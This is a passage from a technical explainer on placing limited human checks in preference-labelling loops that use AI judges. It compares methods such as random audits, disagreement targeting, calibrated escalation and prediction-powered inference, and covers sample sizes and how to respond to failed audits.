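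Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. On a dataset of 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model's test accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the comparisons (roughly 9,700). On 93,000 comparisons between summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. The researchers then used these reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained new reward models on the new labels, which raised accuracy to 91.8% on the first dataset and 89.6% on the second. They conclude that the method matches full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the effort.

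The researchers collected no new labels for this experiment, and many of the "human" labels they used were not people's choices. They trained a reward model on the datasets' existing labels, then reversed the labels that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25% of the first dataset and 20% of the second. They treated these altered labels as the truth in all their experiments. They made the change because both datasets contain many careless labels, but it also makes the task easier. The altered labels all match one reward model's predictions by construction, so another reward model can probably learn them more easily than people's original choices. If the test set has the same share of reversed labels and the errors are spread evenly across reversed and unreversed labels, 91.8% accuracy on the first dataset's altered labels corresponds to about 71% agreement with the people who labelled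 it.

The policies improved too, but a model measured the improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared them with a baseline trained on example answers.

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random "human" labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, as altered | 55.7% | 60.2% |
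| All human labels, unaltered | 51.0% | 59.4% |

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from targeting the human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that a targeted label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on the first dataset and 5.3 times as much on the second. But their description of the random baseline doesn't mention repeating the human labels or dropping the doubtful ones. When they removed these two steps from *RLTHF*, five rounds of targeted checks raised accuracy on the first dataset only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. A random audit with the same two steps might have closed much of the gap.

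The larger problem for a preference loop is that the reward model learned from the judge, so it can detect labels that are inconsistent with the judge's usual behaviour but not whether that behaviour is wrong. In the earlier example, the judge picks the more confident answer 90% of the time, while people pick it 40% of the time. The reward model opposes the 10% of labels in which the judge picked the cautious answer. People would be most likely to support those labels, yet step 3 would reverse some of them automatically. The researchers also ask users to check a few well-supported labels, fewer than 0.1% of the data, to catch a badly misaligned judge. This check would reveal a judge that is wrong nearly everywhere, but probably not one that is wrong about a single kind of answer.

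### Confident comparisons unlike anything verified

People can also look for shared errors by checking confidently labeled comparisons, starting with those least like any that people have already verified. The reasoning is that a model's confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar material.

*CoAct* combines this placement with checks on uncertain cases. Its policy answers each maths or physics problem eight times. The answer with the most common final result becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the rarest result becomes the rejected one. The pair counts as confident if at least four of the eight answers agree (five for physics). In each round, 150 checks go to the pairs with the least agreement. Another 150 go to the confident pairs whose prompts are furthest, in the policy's internal representations, from those verified in the previous round. The remaining confident pairs keep the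 policy's own labels.

The distance measure found errors very efficiently. In the fourth round with Llama 3 8B, this share of the selected confident pairs had the wrong label:

| Selected from the confident pairs | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Physics (WebInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from verified prompts | 82.56% | 87.32% | 84.17% |
| Least agreement among the eight answers | 70.42% | 74.23% | 72.56% |

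Random selection from the confident pairs found far fewer errors. In the same round, about 10% to 19% of all the labels the policy constructed were wrong, so the outliers were wrong four to nine times as often.

The paper refers to human annotation throughout, but the "oracle" that supplied the checks was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers. Policies trained with checks from GPT-5 without those answers were about as good, and the paper concludes that strong models can substitute for people. That conclusion is fair for maths problems, most of which GPT-5 can solve. But the result is little evidence about preferences, where no reference answer exists and GPT-5 may make the same mistakes as the policy.

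Finding more errors also didn't by itself produce better training data. After four rounds, the full method reached 43.6% on GSM8K, while training on the checked pairs alone reached 36.4%. Randomly chosen checks reached 34.6%, and the best standard selection rule reached 39.4%. On MATH, the checked pairs alone did no better than random ones. The full method's lead came from adding the policy's own labels and new problems modelled on those it had solved correctly.

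Using this placement for preferences requires two changes. Open-ended answers have no final result to count, so the measure of confidence has to come from the selector and the judge, for example by taking pairs on which both strongly favour the same answer. The distance measure should also include the answers, because *CoAct* compares only prompts. If a policy began to write overconfident answers to familiar questions, the distances wouldn't change and the method wouldn't direct checks to those answers. Even with both changes, this placement would miss confident errors that closely resemble verified comparisons, and it would waste checks on prompts that are unusual but easy.

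### What the unchecked labels add

*CoAct* also offers a formula for how much it helps to train on model labels as well as checked ones:

gap with checked labels only / gap with both ≥ √(1 + N_AI × (1 − 2ε)² / N_O)

The gap is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Adding unchecked model labels to the checked ones would divide this gap by √(1 + N_AI(1 − 2ε)² / N_O), where N_O is the number of checked labels, N_AI is the number of unchecked model labels, and ε is the share of model labels that are wrong. With 500 checked labels and 9,500 model labels, of which 15% are wrong, the ratio is √(1 + 9,500 × 0.49 / 500), or about 3.2, so the model labels would cut the gap by more than two thirds. If 50% of the model labels were wrong, they would add nothing.

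The formula assumes symmetric noise, meaning every label is equally likely to be wrong. Such errors average out as labels accumulate. Shared errors violate this assumption because they cluster on particular kinds of comparison.

Suppose the judge errs only on comparisons between a confident and a cautious answer, which make up 20% of the pool, and gets 75% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is still 15%, so the formula still gives a ratio of 3.2. But if people check 500 comparisons at random, they label about 100 of these 2,000, and the judge labels the other 1,900. About 1,425 of those labels are wrong, against 475 correct judge labels and 100 human ones. The policy learns the judge's preference on these comparisons, and a larger pool only reinforces the error.

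The derivation also assumes that both sets of labels are drawn at random from the same pool, but *CoAct* deliberately checks unusual pairs. In addition, it divides an upper limit on one gap by an upper limit on the other, which doesn't establish the ratio between the gaps. The formula is best read as a rough guide to the value of labels with purely random errors.

### Comparisons that resemble known errors

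Once people have found some errors, the developer can search the pool for similar comparisons, so one check can point to many other possible errors. Because this search starts from known errors, it can't find a kind of mistake that no earlier check has found.

The largest project to work this way is described by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built a dataset of 40 million comparisons to train reward models, and people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. The first stage ran for eight rounds:

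1. People label a set of "gold" comparisons. They may use search engines and language models to check facts and code, but they make the final decision.
2. A reward model trains on model-labelled "silver" comparisons, and the gold labels show where it is wrong or unsure.
3. For each gold comparison that the reward model gets wrong, the system retrieves the eight most similar comparisons from an unverified pool. For one it gets right, the number falls with its confidence: four at a probability of 0.6, and one at 0.95. Similarity depends on the conversation and on a description of the task and the qualities a good answer should have.
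4. A group of language models labels the retrieved comparisons. Their prompts include similar gold comparisons as examples.

People's labels therefore both expose the reward model's errors and guide the models that label the neighbours. A developer with a smaller pool could also send the neighbours to people, which would be safer when the judge makes the same error as the reward model.

The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, support using people. In the first round, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them by human labels raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Adding similar gold examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over the same models without them. That test used a random sample of comparisons, so it shows the value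 of the examples but not of searching near known errors, which no ablation isolates.

The researchers also varied what the human labellers had to work with:

| What the labellers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| A description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The description, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

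A poorly equipped check was worth about an eighth as much as a well-equipped one. For a fixed budget, it may be better to have people check fewer comparisons and give them time to verify the facts. But labellers followed guidelines that a model had drafted for each comparison, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this structure may miss minority preferences. A loop meant to learn a particular population's preferences should let labellers overrule the guidelines.

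The second stage involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage gave an existing label a probability above 0.5, the system kept the label without further checks. This is a very low bar, since the reward model only has to agree with the label. Language models relabelled the remaining comparisons. A second filter used another reward model, trained only on the human-verified labels. It kept a comparison if that model agreed with the label and so did either the language models or the best reward model.

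To test the filters, people labelled a sample of the pairs that the system had kept and of those whose labels it had reversed:

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Reward model trained only on verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| The last two together | 86% | 92% |

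These results are good for an automatic stage, but they depend on human labels. The two older models together did no better than the stronger of them alone (72% and 61%), so agreement between models helped only after human labels had corrected them. Even with the best filter, people rejected 14% of the labels that the system kept. The filter's models had agreed with these wrong labels, and the second stage has no way to find them.

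The first stage did much worse without human guidance. After eight rounds its reward model scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 with human guidance and 72.2 for training on the uncurated data. When both versions also trained on the reversed labels, the one without human guidance scored 74.5 and the one with it scored 83.0. On this evidence, the human labels were responsible for most of the improvement, although the language models in these experiments are now old and stronger ones might narrow the gap.

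### Escalation below a calibrated threshold

The placements so far don't determine how many comparisons the judge can safely label alone. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets a threshold on the judge's confidence so that its accepted labels agree with people at a rate the developer chooses in advance.

The developer first collects human labels on a calibration set of, say, 500 comparisons. Starting from a very high threshold, the method looks at the calibration comparisons above it and counts how often the judge disagrees with people. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample:

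upper limit = the largest rate R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here n is the number of calibration comparisons above the threshold, k is the number of disagreements among them, and Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements expected by chance if the true rate is R, which varies from sample to sample. δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, usually 10%. If 20 of 300 comparisons are disagreements, the observed rate is 6.7% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold meets a target of 10%. With 25 disagreements, the limit is about 11% and the threshold fails. The method lowers the threshold step by step until one fails, then keeps the one before it.

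The loop accepts the judge's label when the judge's confidence is above the threshold. If it is below, Jung and colleagues pass the comparison to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and the system gives no label if no judge is confident enough. In a preference loop, those unlabelled comparisons should go to people.

The method works with any measure of confidence, but a poor one leaves more comparisons unlabelled. Judges' own stated probabilities were far too high. Prompting the judge five times, each time with a few example labels from a different person, and averaging the results gave better estimates. When GPT-4 judged summaries, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.196 to 0.039.

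They repeated each test with 1,000 random splits between calibration and test data, using existing human labels:

| Data | Target agreement | Agreement reached the target | Comparisons labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | in 90.8% of runs | 55.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | in 91.0% of runs | 63.2% |

GPT-4 never reached either target when it had to label every comparison. The guarantee holds about as often as it should in theory, but at a target of 90% it would leave about 4,400 of 10,000 comparisons for people, and the developer in the example can check only 500. Calibration alone would use up those 500 checks. People also find the comparisons below the threshold harder. On Chatbot Arena, annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on these comparisons and 90.2% of the time on the accepted ones.

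The guarantee requires the calibration comparisons to be random draws from the same distribution that the judge will label. An acquisition rule breaks this condition if the developer calibrates on the whole pool and then applies the threshold to the selected comparisons. Policy training breaks it again in every round. The researchers tested a change in distribution by calibrating on answers from one group of models and testing on answers from another, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. That is reassuring about ordinary differences between models, but none of those models had trained against the judge. A policy that has learned which answers the judge rates highly will produce the ones on which the judge's confidence is least justified.

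Even with fresh calibration labels every round, the guarantee covers only the average disagreement rate. If the loop accepts 6,000 labels at a disagreement rate of 10%, the 600 wrong labels could all concern overconfident answers. Sending only low-confidence labels to people would miss all 600, because the judge labeled them with high confidence.

Later work has extended the approach without removing this limit. *SCOPE* (2026) also keeps the error rate among accepted comparisons below a chosen level, but uses a different statistical method. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that the earlier guarantee becomes unreliable when a judge picks the best of many answers, because higher confidence no longer reliably means fewer errors. It addresses this by narrowing the candidates to a short list before the judge chooses. The warning is relevant to any loop whose judge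 ranks all the candidates for a prompt at once.

### Learning where human labels help

All of these placements rely on a rule someone wrote in advance. A router can instead learn from past data which comparisons benefit from a human label. One such method is hybrid preference routing (HyPER), which Miranda and colleagues developed in 2025. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) says that HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixtures of human and model labels, then chooses the routing with the best prediction. The HyPER experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers. They did not establish whether a policy trained with DPO or reinforcement learning would also benefit.

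*Who Should We Listen to More?* considers whose preferences the human checks protect, which the other methods mostly ignore. It sends selected comparisons to people and the rest to a model, then assesses how well the resulting labels represent each of several personas. A router that maximises average accuracy could use human checks for the majority's preferences and leave a minority's to the model. Developers can guard against this by recording which groups the checked comparisons and the labellers come from.

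A learned router also needs labelled data before it can be used. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one in e-commerce that decides which items a model can label with little computation, which need longer reasoning and which should go to a person. The router learned from labels that the company had to collect before launch anyway, and the paper doesn't claim that it would be worthwhile if all those labels had to be collected just for the router. In a preference loop, the router's training data becomes outdated as the policy changes, so the router may keep sending people the kinds of comparisons that were difficult several rounds ago.

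### Choosing a placement

None of these studies tests the placements against one another on the same comparisons with new labels from people. Until one does, the safest plan is to reserve some checks in every round for a random audit, the only placement that doesn't depend on a model's confidence, a model's measure of similarity or an error someone has already found. If the audit reveals a pattern of errors, most of the remaining checks should go to similar comparisons to learn how far it extends. Otherwise, disagreements are the best place to repair labels, and confident outliers are worth some checks if the prompts have recently changed. Escalation below a threshold suits developers who can afford human labels for a third or more of their comparisons.

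| Placement | What it finds | What it misses | Main evidence and source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Every kind of error, in proportion to its frequency | Rare errors | Follows from random sampling |
| Selector's most uncertain cases | Errors the selector is unsure about | Blind spots | Melo and colleagues: people |
| Selector-judge disagreements | Errors that only one model makes | All shared errors | Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues: human labels, 20% to 25% of them reversed by a model |
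| Confident cases unlike anything verified | Confident errors on unfamiliar prompts | Confident errors on familiar prompts | *CoAct*: GPT-5 with reference answers |
| Cases resembling known errors | More errors of a known kind | Kinds of error that no check has found | Liu, Zeng and colleagues: people and models, with no separate test of the placement |
| Below a calibrated threshold | Errors the judge is unsure about | The judge's confident errors | Jung and colleagues: people |
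| Learned router | Cases like those where human labels helped before | New kinds of error | HyPER: tested on reward models and answer selection, not policy training |

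## Deciding how many checks to make and what to do with the results

Developers use human checks to estimate how often the judge is wrong, to detect a rare but serious fault, or to correct labels before training. Each purpose needs a different sample, and five hundred checks are plenty for some but far too few for others.

### Sample sizes for three purposes

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate an error rate. Its 95% margin is:

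margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the judge is wrong on 15% of 500 checked comparisons, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 12% and 18%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. A group of comparisons that makes up a tenth of the pool gets only about 50 of the 500 checks, which gives a margin of 10 points. A developer who wants separate error rates for several groups needs enough checks for each one.

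To catch a rare fault, the sample has to be large enough that it probably contains at least one case. If the fault affects a share r of comparisons, n random checks all miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 300, that probability is about 5%, so finding no errors in 300 checks still allows a rate of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean checks estimates the highest rate that the result still allows. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 clean checks.

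Putting a low upper bound on a fault's rate takes far fewer checks if the fault can occur only in a known group. If it affects only refusals, and refusals make up 10% of the pool, 300 clean checks on refusals put the upper bound at about 1% of refusals, or 0.1% of the pool.

Correcting labels doesn't require an estimate, so checks can be compared by their cost per correction. In the running example of 10,000 comparisons, the judge is wrong on 486 of the 1,472 where it disagrees with the selector and on 1,014 of the 8,528 where they agree. One correction therefore takes about three checks among the disagreements ($15 at $5 per check), more than eight among the agreements ($42), and nearly seven in a random sample ($33).

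### Weighting targeted checks

Checks aimed at likely errors exaggerate the error rate. If the developer checks 250 disagreements and 250 agreements, people will find about 83 judge errors in the first group and 30 in the second. The raw error rate is about 22%, although the judge is wrong on only 15% of the pool. Weighting each group by its share of the pool removes the exaggeration:

0.1472 × 33.0% + 0.8528 × 11.9% = 15.0%

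The same calculation works for single comparisons if you weight each one by 1 divided by its probability of selection. A disagreement had a 17% chance of being checked, so each checked disagreement counts as about 6 comparisons. An agreement had a 2.9% chance, so each checked agreement counts as about 34.

The even split is slightly less precise than a random audit, with a standard error of 1.8 points against 1.6. The most precise split, with about 100 checks on disagreements and 400 on agreements, would lower the standard error only to 1.5 points, so there is little reason to give up random sampling if the aim is just to estimate the rate.

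Weighting can't correct for comparisons that could never have been selected. If the developer checks only disagreements, the weighted estimate is 4.9%, because the sample contains none of the 1,014 shared errors.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a selector that picks comparisons one at a time and never picks the same one twice. Simply dividing by the selection probability is biased in this case, because the pool shrinks after each pick. The weight for the m-th pick is:

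v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of picks, and q is the probability that the selector picks this comparison next. For the first of 500 picks from 10,000, a comparison with an average chance of being picked gets a weight of 1. One five times as likely gets 0.24, and one a fifth as likely gets 4.8. Rules that always take the highest-ranked comparison give all the others a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest fixing this by occasionally picking at random.

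They also found that weights which improve an evaluation can make training worse. The weights improved results for linear regressions trained on actively selected data, but for small neural networks trained to classify images, they made no difference or slightly reduced performance. They think this happens because two biases partly cancel. Active selection picks hard examples, which makes the model's loss look too high, while a flexible network fits its training examples too well, which makes the loss look too low. The weights remove only the first bias, so it no longer offsets the second. Developers should therefore always weight targeted checks when they estimate an error rate, but should test whether weighting helps before they use it to train a selector or policy.

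### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Often the developer wants to know how people would compare two policies, and the judge's errors matter only because they distort the answer. In that case, the judge's labels on unchecked comparisons can make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that does this without assuming anything about how the model makes its predictions:

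estimate = judge's rate on unchecked comparisons + (people's rate on checked ones − judge's rate on checked ones)

In the sixth round of the earlier drift example, the judge picks the current policy over the starting one 85% of the time. Suppose people check a random 500 of these comparisons and prefer the current policy in 61%, while the judge picks it in 86% of the same 500. The estimate of how often people would prefer the current policy across all the comparisons is 85% + (61% − 86%) = 60%. The judge's bias cancels because it appears in both of the judge's rates.

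A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on checked ones + λ × (judge's rate on unchecked ones − judge's rate on checked ones)

At λ = 0 the formula leaves out the judge's verdicts, and at λ = 1 it becomes the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. In large samples, the tuned version is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. But λ also has to be estimated from the data, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that model labels don't always help, especially when they are close to uninformative.

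### Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity

An older correction comes from medical testing, where researchers have to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

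For the current policy's win rate against the starting policy, sensitivity is how often the judge picks the current policy's answer when people prefer it, and specificity is how often the judge picks the starting policy's answer when people prefer that one. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a judged win rate of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%, so the judge's errors account for all of the apparent improvement.

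The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the estimates. The table compares the methods for two invented judges, using 10,000 comparisons, 500 random human checks and a true win rate of 60%. Both judges have a sensitivity of 95%. The weak judge has a specificity of 30%, which produces the 85% judged win rate in the drift example.

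| Method | Weak judge (J = 0.25) | Strong judge (J = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw win rate | 25 points too high | 1 point too low |
| Human labels only | ±4.3 points | ±4.3 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | ±12.1 points | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±4.4 points | ±2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±4.0 points | ±2.1 points |

With the weak judge, the sensitivity-specificity correction gives a margin almost three times as wide as using human labels alone. When a policy wins about half of its comparisons and the judge errs equally in both directions, the judge must be right about 85% of the time for the correction to do as well as human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

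When there are very few human labels, limiting the estimates of the judge's error rates to a plausible range can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to calculate a range for each error rate, then looks for the win or failure rate that fits best while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This adds a little bias but reduces random error. A version that treats the judge's confident and uncertain verdicts separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

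### Old calibration and weak judges

The sensitivity-specificity correction is useful in a preference loop because it can reuse old human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it remains valid when the true win rate changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs human labels on the comparisons being measured.

In a loop, drift is likely to change the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In round 1 of the drift example, they could have been 78% and 69%. Correcting the judge's 58% win rate with those figures gives 57%, which matches the win rate from people. Applying the same correction to the judge's 85% win rate in round 6 gives (0.85 + 0.69 − 1) / 0.47 = 115%, which is impossible.

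Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

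Tuned prediction-powered estimates, with separate human labels for each model, at least put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true difference. On maths questions, where J was higher and didn't differ clearly between the models, the shared correction still made Gemma appear 8.9 points behind when the two were nearly tied.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with intervals. If J is low or differs between models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result. In a preference loop, this means collecting new human labels every round and using the tuned prediction-powered estimate. If J is near zero, reporting the human labels alone is simpler and safer.

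### The limit on what a judge can add

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most double the value of human labels. With such a judge, 500 random human checks are worth at most 1,000 without the judge, however many comparisons it labels.

The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. Among methods that give an unbiased estimate from random checks, the greatest possible gain is:

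value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, either by answering correctly or by winning a comparison. The limit is therefore 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

For win rates, the condition can be misleading. It covers a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time when the policy wins 85% of its comparisons, but not when the policy wins only half, so the developer then has to use the formula. At a 50% win rate, a judge that agrees with people 75% of the time and errs equally in both directions has a ρ of 0.5. With that judge, each human label counts as 1.33 labels, so 500 checks count as about 667. To more than double the value of the checks, the judge would have to agree with people more than 85% of the time, and two people typically agree on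 preferences less often than that.

High agreement alone doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose people prefer the current policy's answer in 90% of comparisons, and a judge picks it in a random 90% without reading the answers. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and has no overall bias, but its verdicts are worthless because they are unrelated to people's.

In tests with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain was below two, and often much smaller, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are old, but the theorem applies equally to new ones because it compares the judge with the evaluated model. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. For example, it rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model.

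The correlation formula also shows why it's hard to estimate the judge's error rate with few checks. The judge's verdicts can't predict its own errors, so the developer needs another signal, such as disagreement with the selector. In the running example, that signal has a correlation of only 0.21 with the judge's errors, so 500 checks with it give an estimate about as precise as 520 checks without it.

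### Checking uncertain comparisons more often

Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes random checks, and targeted ones can sometimes do better. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each comparison its own probability of a check, which rises with the model's uncertainty. The estimate is the average over all comparisons of:

judge's verdict + (human verdict − judge's verdict) / probability of a check

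The second term applies only to checked comparisons. The most efficient method is to check each comparison with probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on it. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, this method saved up to about 80% of the labels that classical methods needed.

Checking mostly the comparisons the judge is uncertain about can make the estimated error rate less precise, because the judge also makes mistakes when it is confident. A mistake on a comparison with a 1% chance of being checked counts 100 times if it is checked and not at all if it isn't. Suppose the judge is uncertain about 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons and gets 25% of them wrong, and is confident about the other 8,000 and gets 12.5% of them wrong. With 400 checks on the uncertain comparisons and 100 on the confident ones, the estimated error rate has a standard error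 of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample of 500.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, saw this happen in survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. When they deliberately used a poorly trained model, checking the cases it was uncertain about gave noisier estimates than checking random cases. Their remedy is to mix the two plans in proportions based on an estimate of the model's actual errors. In the example above, an equal mixture puts 250 checks on each group and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points.

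Later methods adapt the plan further. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns from the data how strongly to follow the uncertainty scores. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu and Candès, 2026) uses earlier answers to choose each new check, and reports that the extra adaptivity can hurt as well as help. Models in a preference loop tend to share confident errors, so a mostly random plan is the safer default.

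The number of checks should also depend on their cost. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of comparisons to check at random when the budget covers both kinds of label:

share to check = √((judge's cost / person's cost) × E / (V − E))

E is the mean squared difference between the judge's verdict and the person's, and V is the variance of people's verdicts. For a policy that wins half its comparisons, V is 0.25. If the judge is wrong on 15% of comparisons, and a label costs 1 cent from the judge and $5 from a person, the best share for a person to check is √(0.002 × 0.15 / 0.10), or 5.5%, which is about 550 checks per 10,000 comparisons.

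If the judge is wrong on 20%, the share rises to 8.9%. At 25%, the formula implies that people should label everything, because the judge's yes-or-no verdicts add more noise than they remove. If the same judge gave calibrated probabilities instead, E would fall to 0.19 and the share to 7.7%, making the judge useful again. But these shares are for estimating an average preference cheaply, and can't be used to work out how many checks it takes to find a rare fault.

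### Using the corrections in training

The factor-of-two limit is a theorem about unbiased estimates of a single average, so it doesn't prove the same limit for training. Training fits a model to many kinds of comparison, and somewhat biased labels can still improve that model. For example, a policy can learn a lot about coding questions from a judge that is right about them, without any human checks.

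Removing the judge's bias from training is closer to the evaluation problem, since it relies on human labels to measure that bias. Several recent methods apply the prediction-powered formula to the training loss:

corrected loss = loss on all judge labels − (loss on judge labels for checked comparisons − loss on human labels for the same comparisons)

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses this approach for DPO and adds weights for cases where the human-labelled answers came from a different source. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a weight λ that can be set anywhere from using human labels alone to applying the full correction. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) adjusts that weight during training.

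In the earlier example, the judge picks the more confident answer 90% of the time and people pick it 40% of the time. The corrected loss should train the policy to match the 40% rate. But if people have checked only 100 such comparisons, the estimated correction has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 500 checks in a pool of 10,000, each checked comparison also has as much influence on the correction as 20 ordinary ones, and a large network could memorise it.

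The most encouraging results come from image generation. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that corrected training beat training on uncorrected model labels, with the largest gains where those labels differed most from people's preferences. Corrected training was competitive with training on human labels throughout, but used substantially fewer of them. These results are a good reason to try the method on language models, though a preference loop adds a selector and repeated rounds. Developers should compare it with simply replacing the wrong labels that people find.

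### When the checkers make mistakes

All these calculations treat human labels as correct. If the judge is wrong on 15% of comparisons and the checkers make independent mistakes on 5%, the judge will appear to be wrong on 18.5% (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05). The distortion is much worse for a rare fault. A true rate of 1% appears as 5.9%, and most of the reported errors are false alarms.

Having a second person review every reported error, and counting only those both people agree on, lowers the estimate too far, to 13.8%. The second review removes false alarms but can't restore judge errors that the first checker missed. Taking the majority of three independent labels on *every* sampled comparison gives 15.5%, much closer to the truth, but needs up to three times as many labels. Double-checking all the reported errors and a random sample of the rest is a compromise that needs fewer labels.

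Missed errors also weaken a clean result. If checkers miss half the cases of a fault, 300 checks that find none provide only as much evidence as 150 perfect checks, and the fault rate could be as high as 2% rather than 1%.

Taking a majority vote among checkers doesn't help when they share the judge's mistake. If a confident tone misleads both, the audit will count the judge's error as a correct label. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers as well as to language models, since both can be biased substitutes for the labels the developer wants. For factual answers, having experts take the time to verify a few can show how often ordinary checkers go wrong. On matters of taste, people may disagree without anyone being wrong, so the developer should record how the votes divided.

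### Reusing checked comparisons

Training on the comparisons used in an audit saves money on human labels, but it makes the next audit misleading if that audit uses the same comparisons, just as a revised rubric looks better on the labels it was fitted to. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) likewise notes that prediction-powered inference is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate.

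Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a way to use a small set of labels for both training and the estimate. One version divides the human labels into five parts and trains five models, each on four of them. Each model then predicts the part it hasn't seen, so every label serves both purposes. This works for a small reward model, but training five copies of a policy would rarely be practical.

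In a preference loop, a simpler solution is to draw a new audit sample each round. Once the developer has recorded the results and decided how to respond, the old sample can go into training. The fixed test set and near-copies of its comparisons must still stay out. If the developer uses an audit to choose between several judges or rubrics, they should measure the winner on a new sample, because the best of several results is partly luck.

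### Responding to a failed check

A high error rate may come from confusing instructions or careless checkers, so the developer should first have someone else relabel some of the reported errors. If the errors are real, the developer should then find out which comparisons are affected and when the problem began.

| What the checks show | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge is wrong about one identifiable kind of comparison | Relabel that group and send new comparisons of that kind to people |
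| Errors occur across many kinds | Change the judge's evidence, rubric or model, then relabel everything since the last passed audit |
| The labels are now right, but the selector still predicts the old ones | Retrain the selector from a version that predates the faulty labels |
| People like the new policy less, or nobody can find the cause | Stop and return to the last policy that passed |

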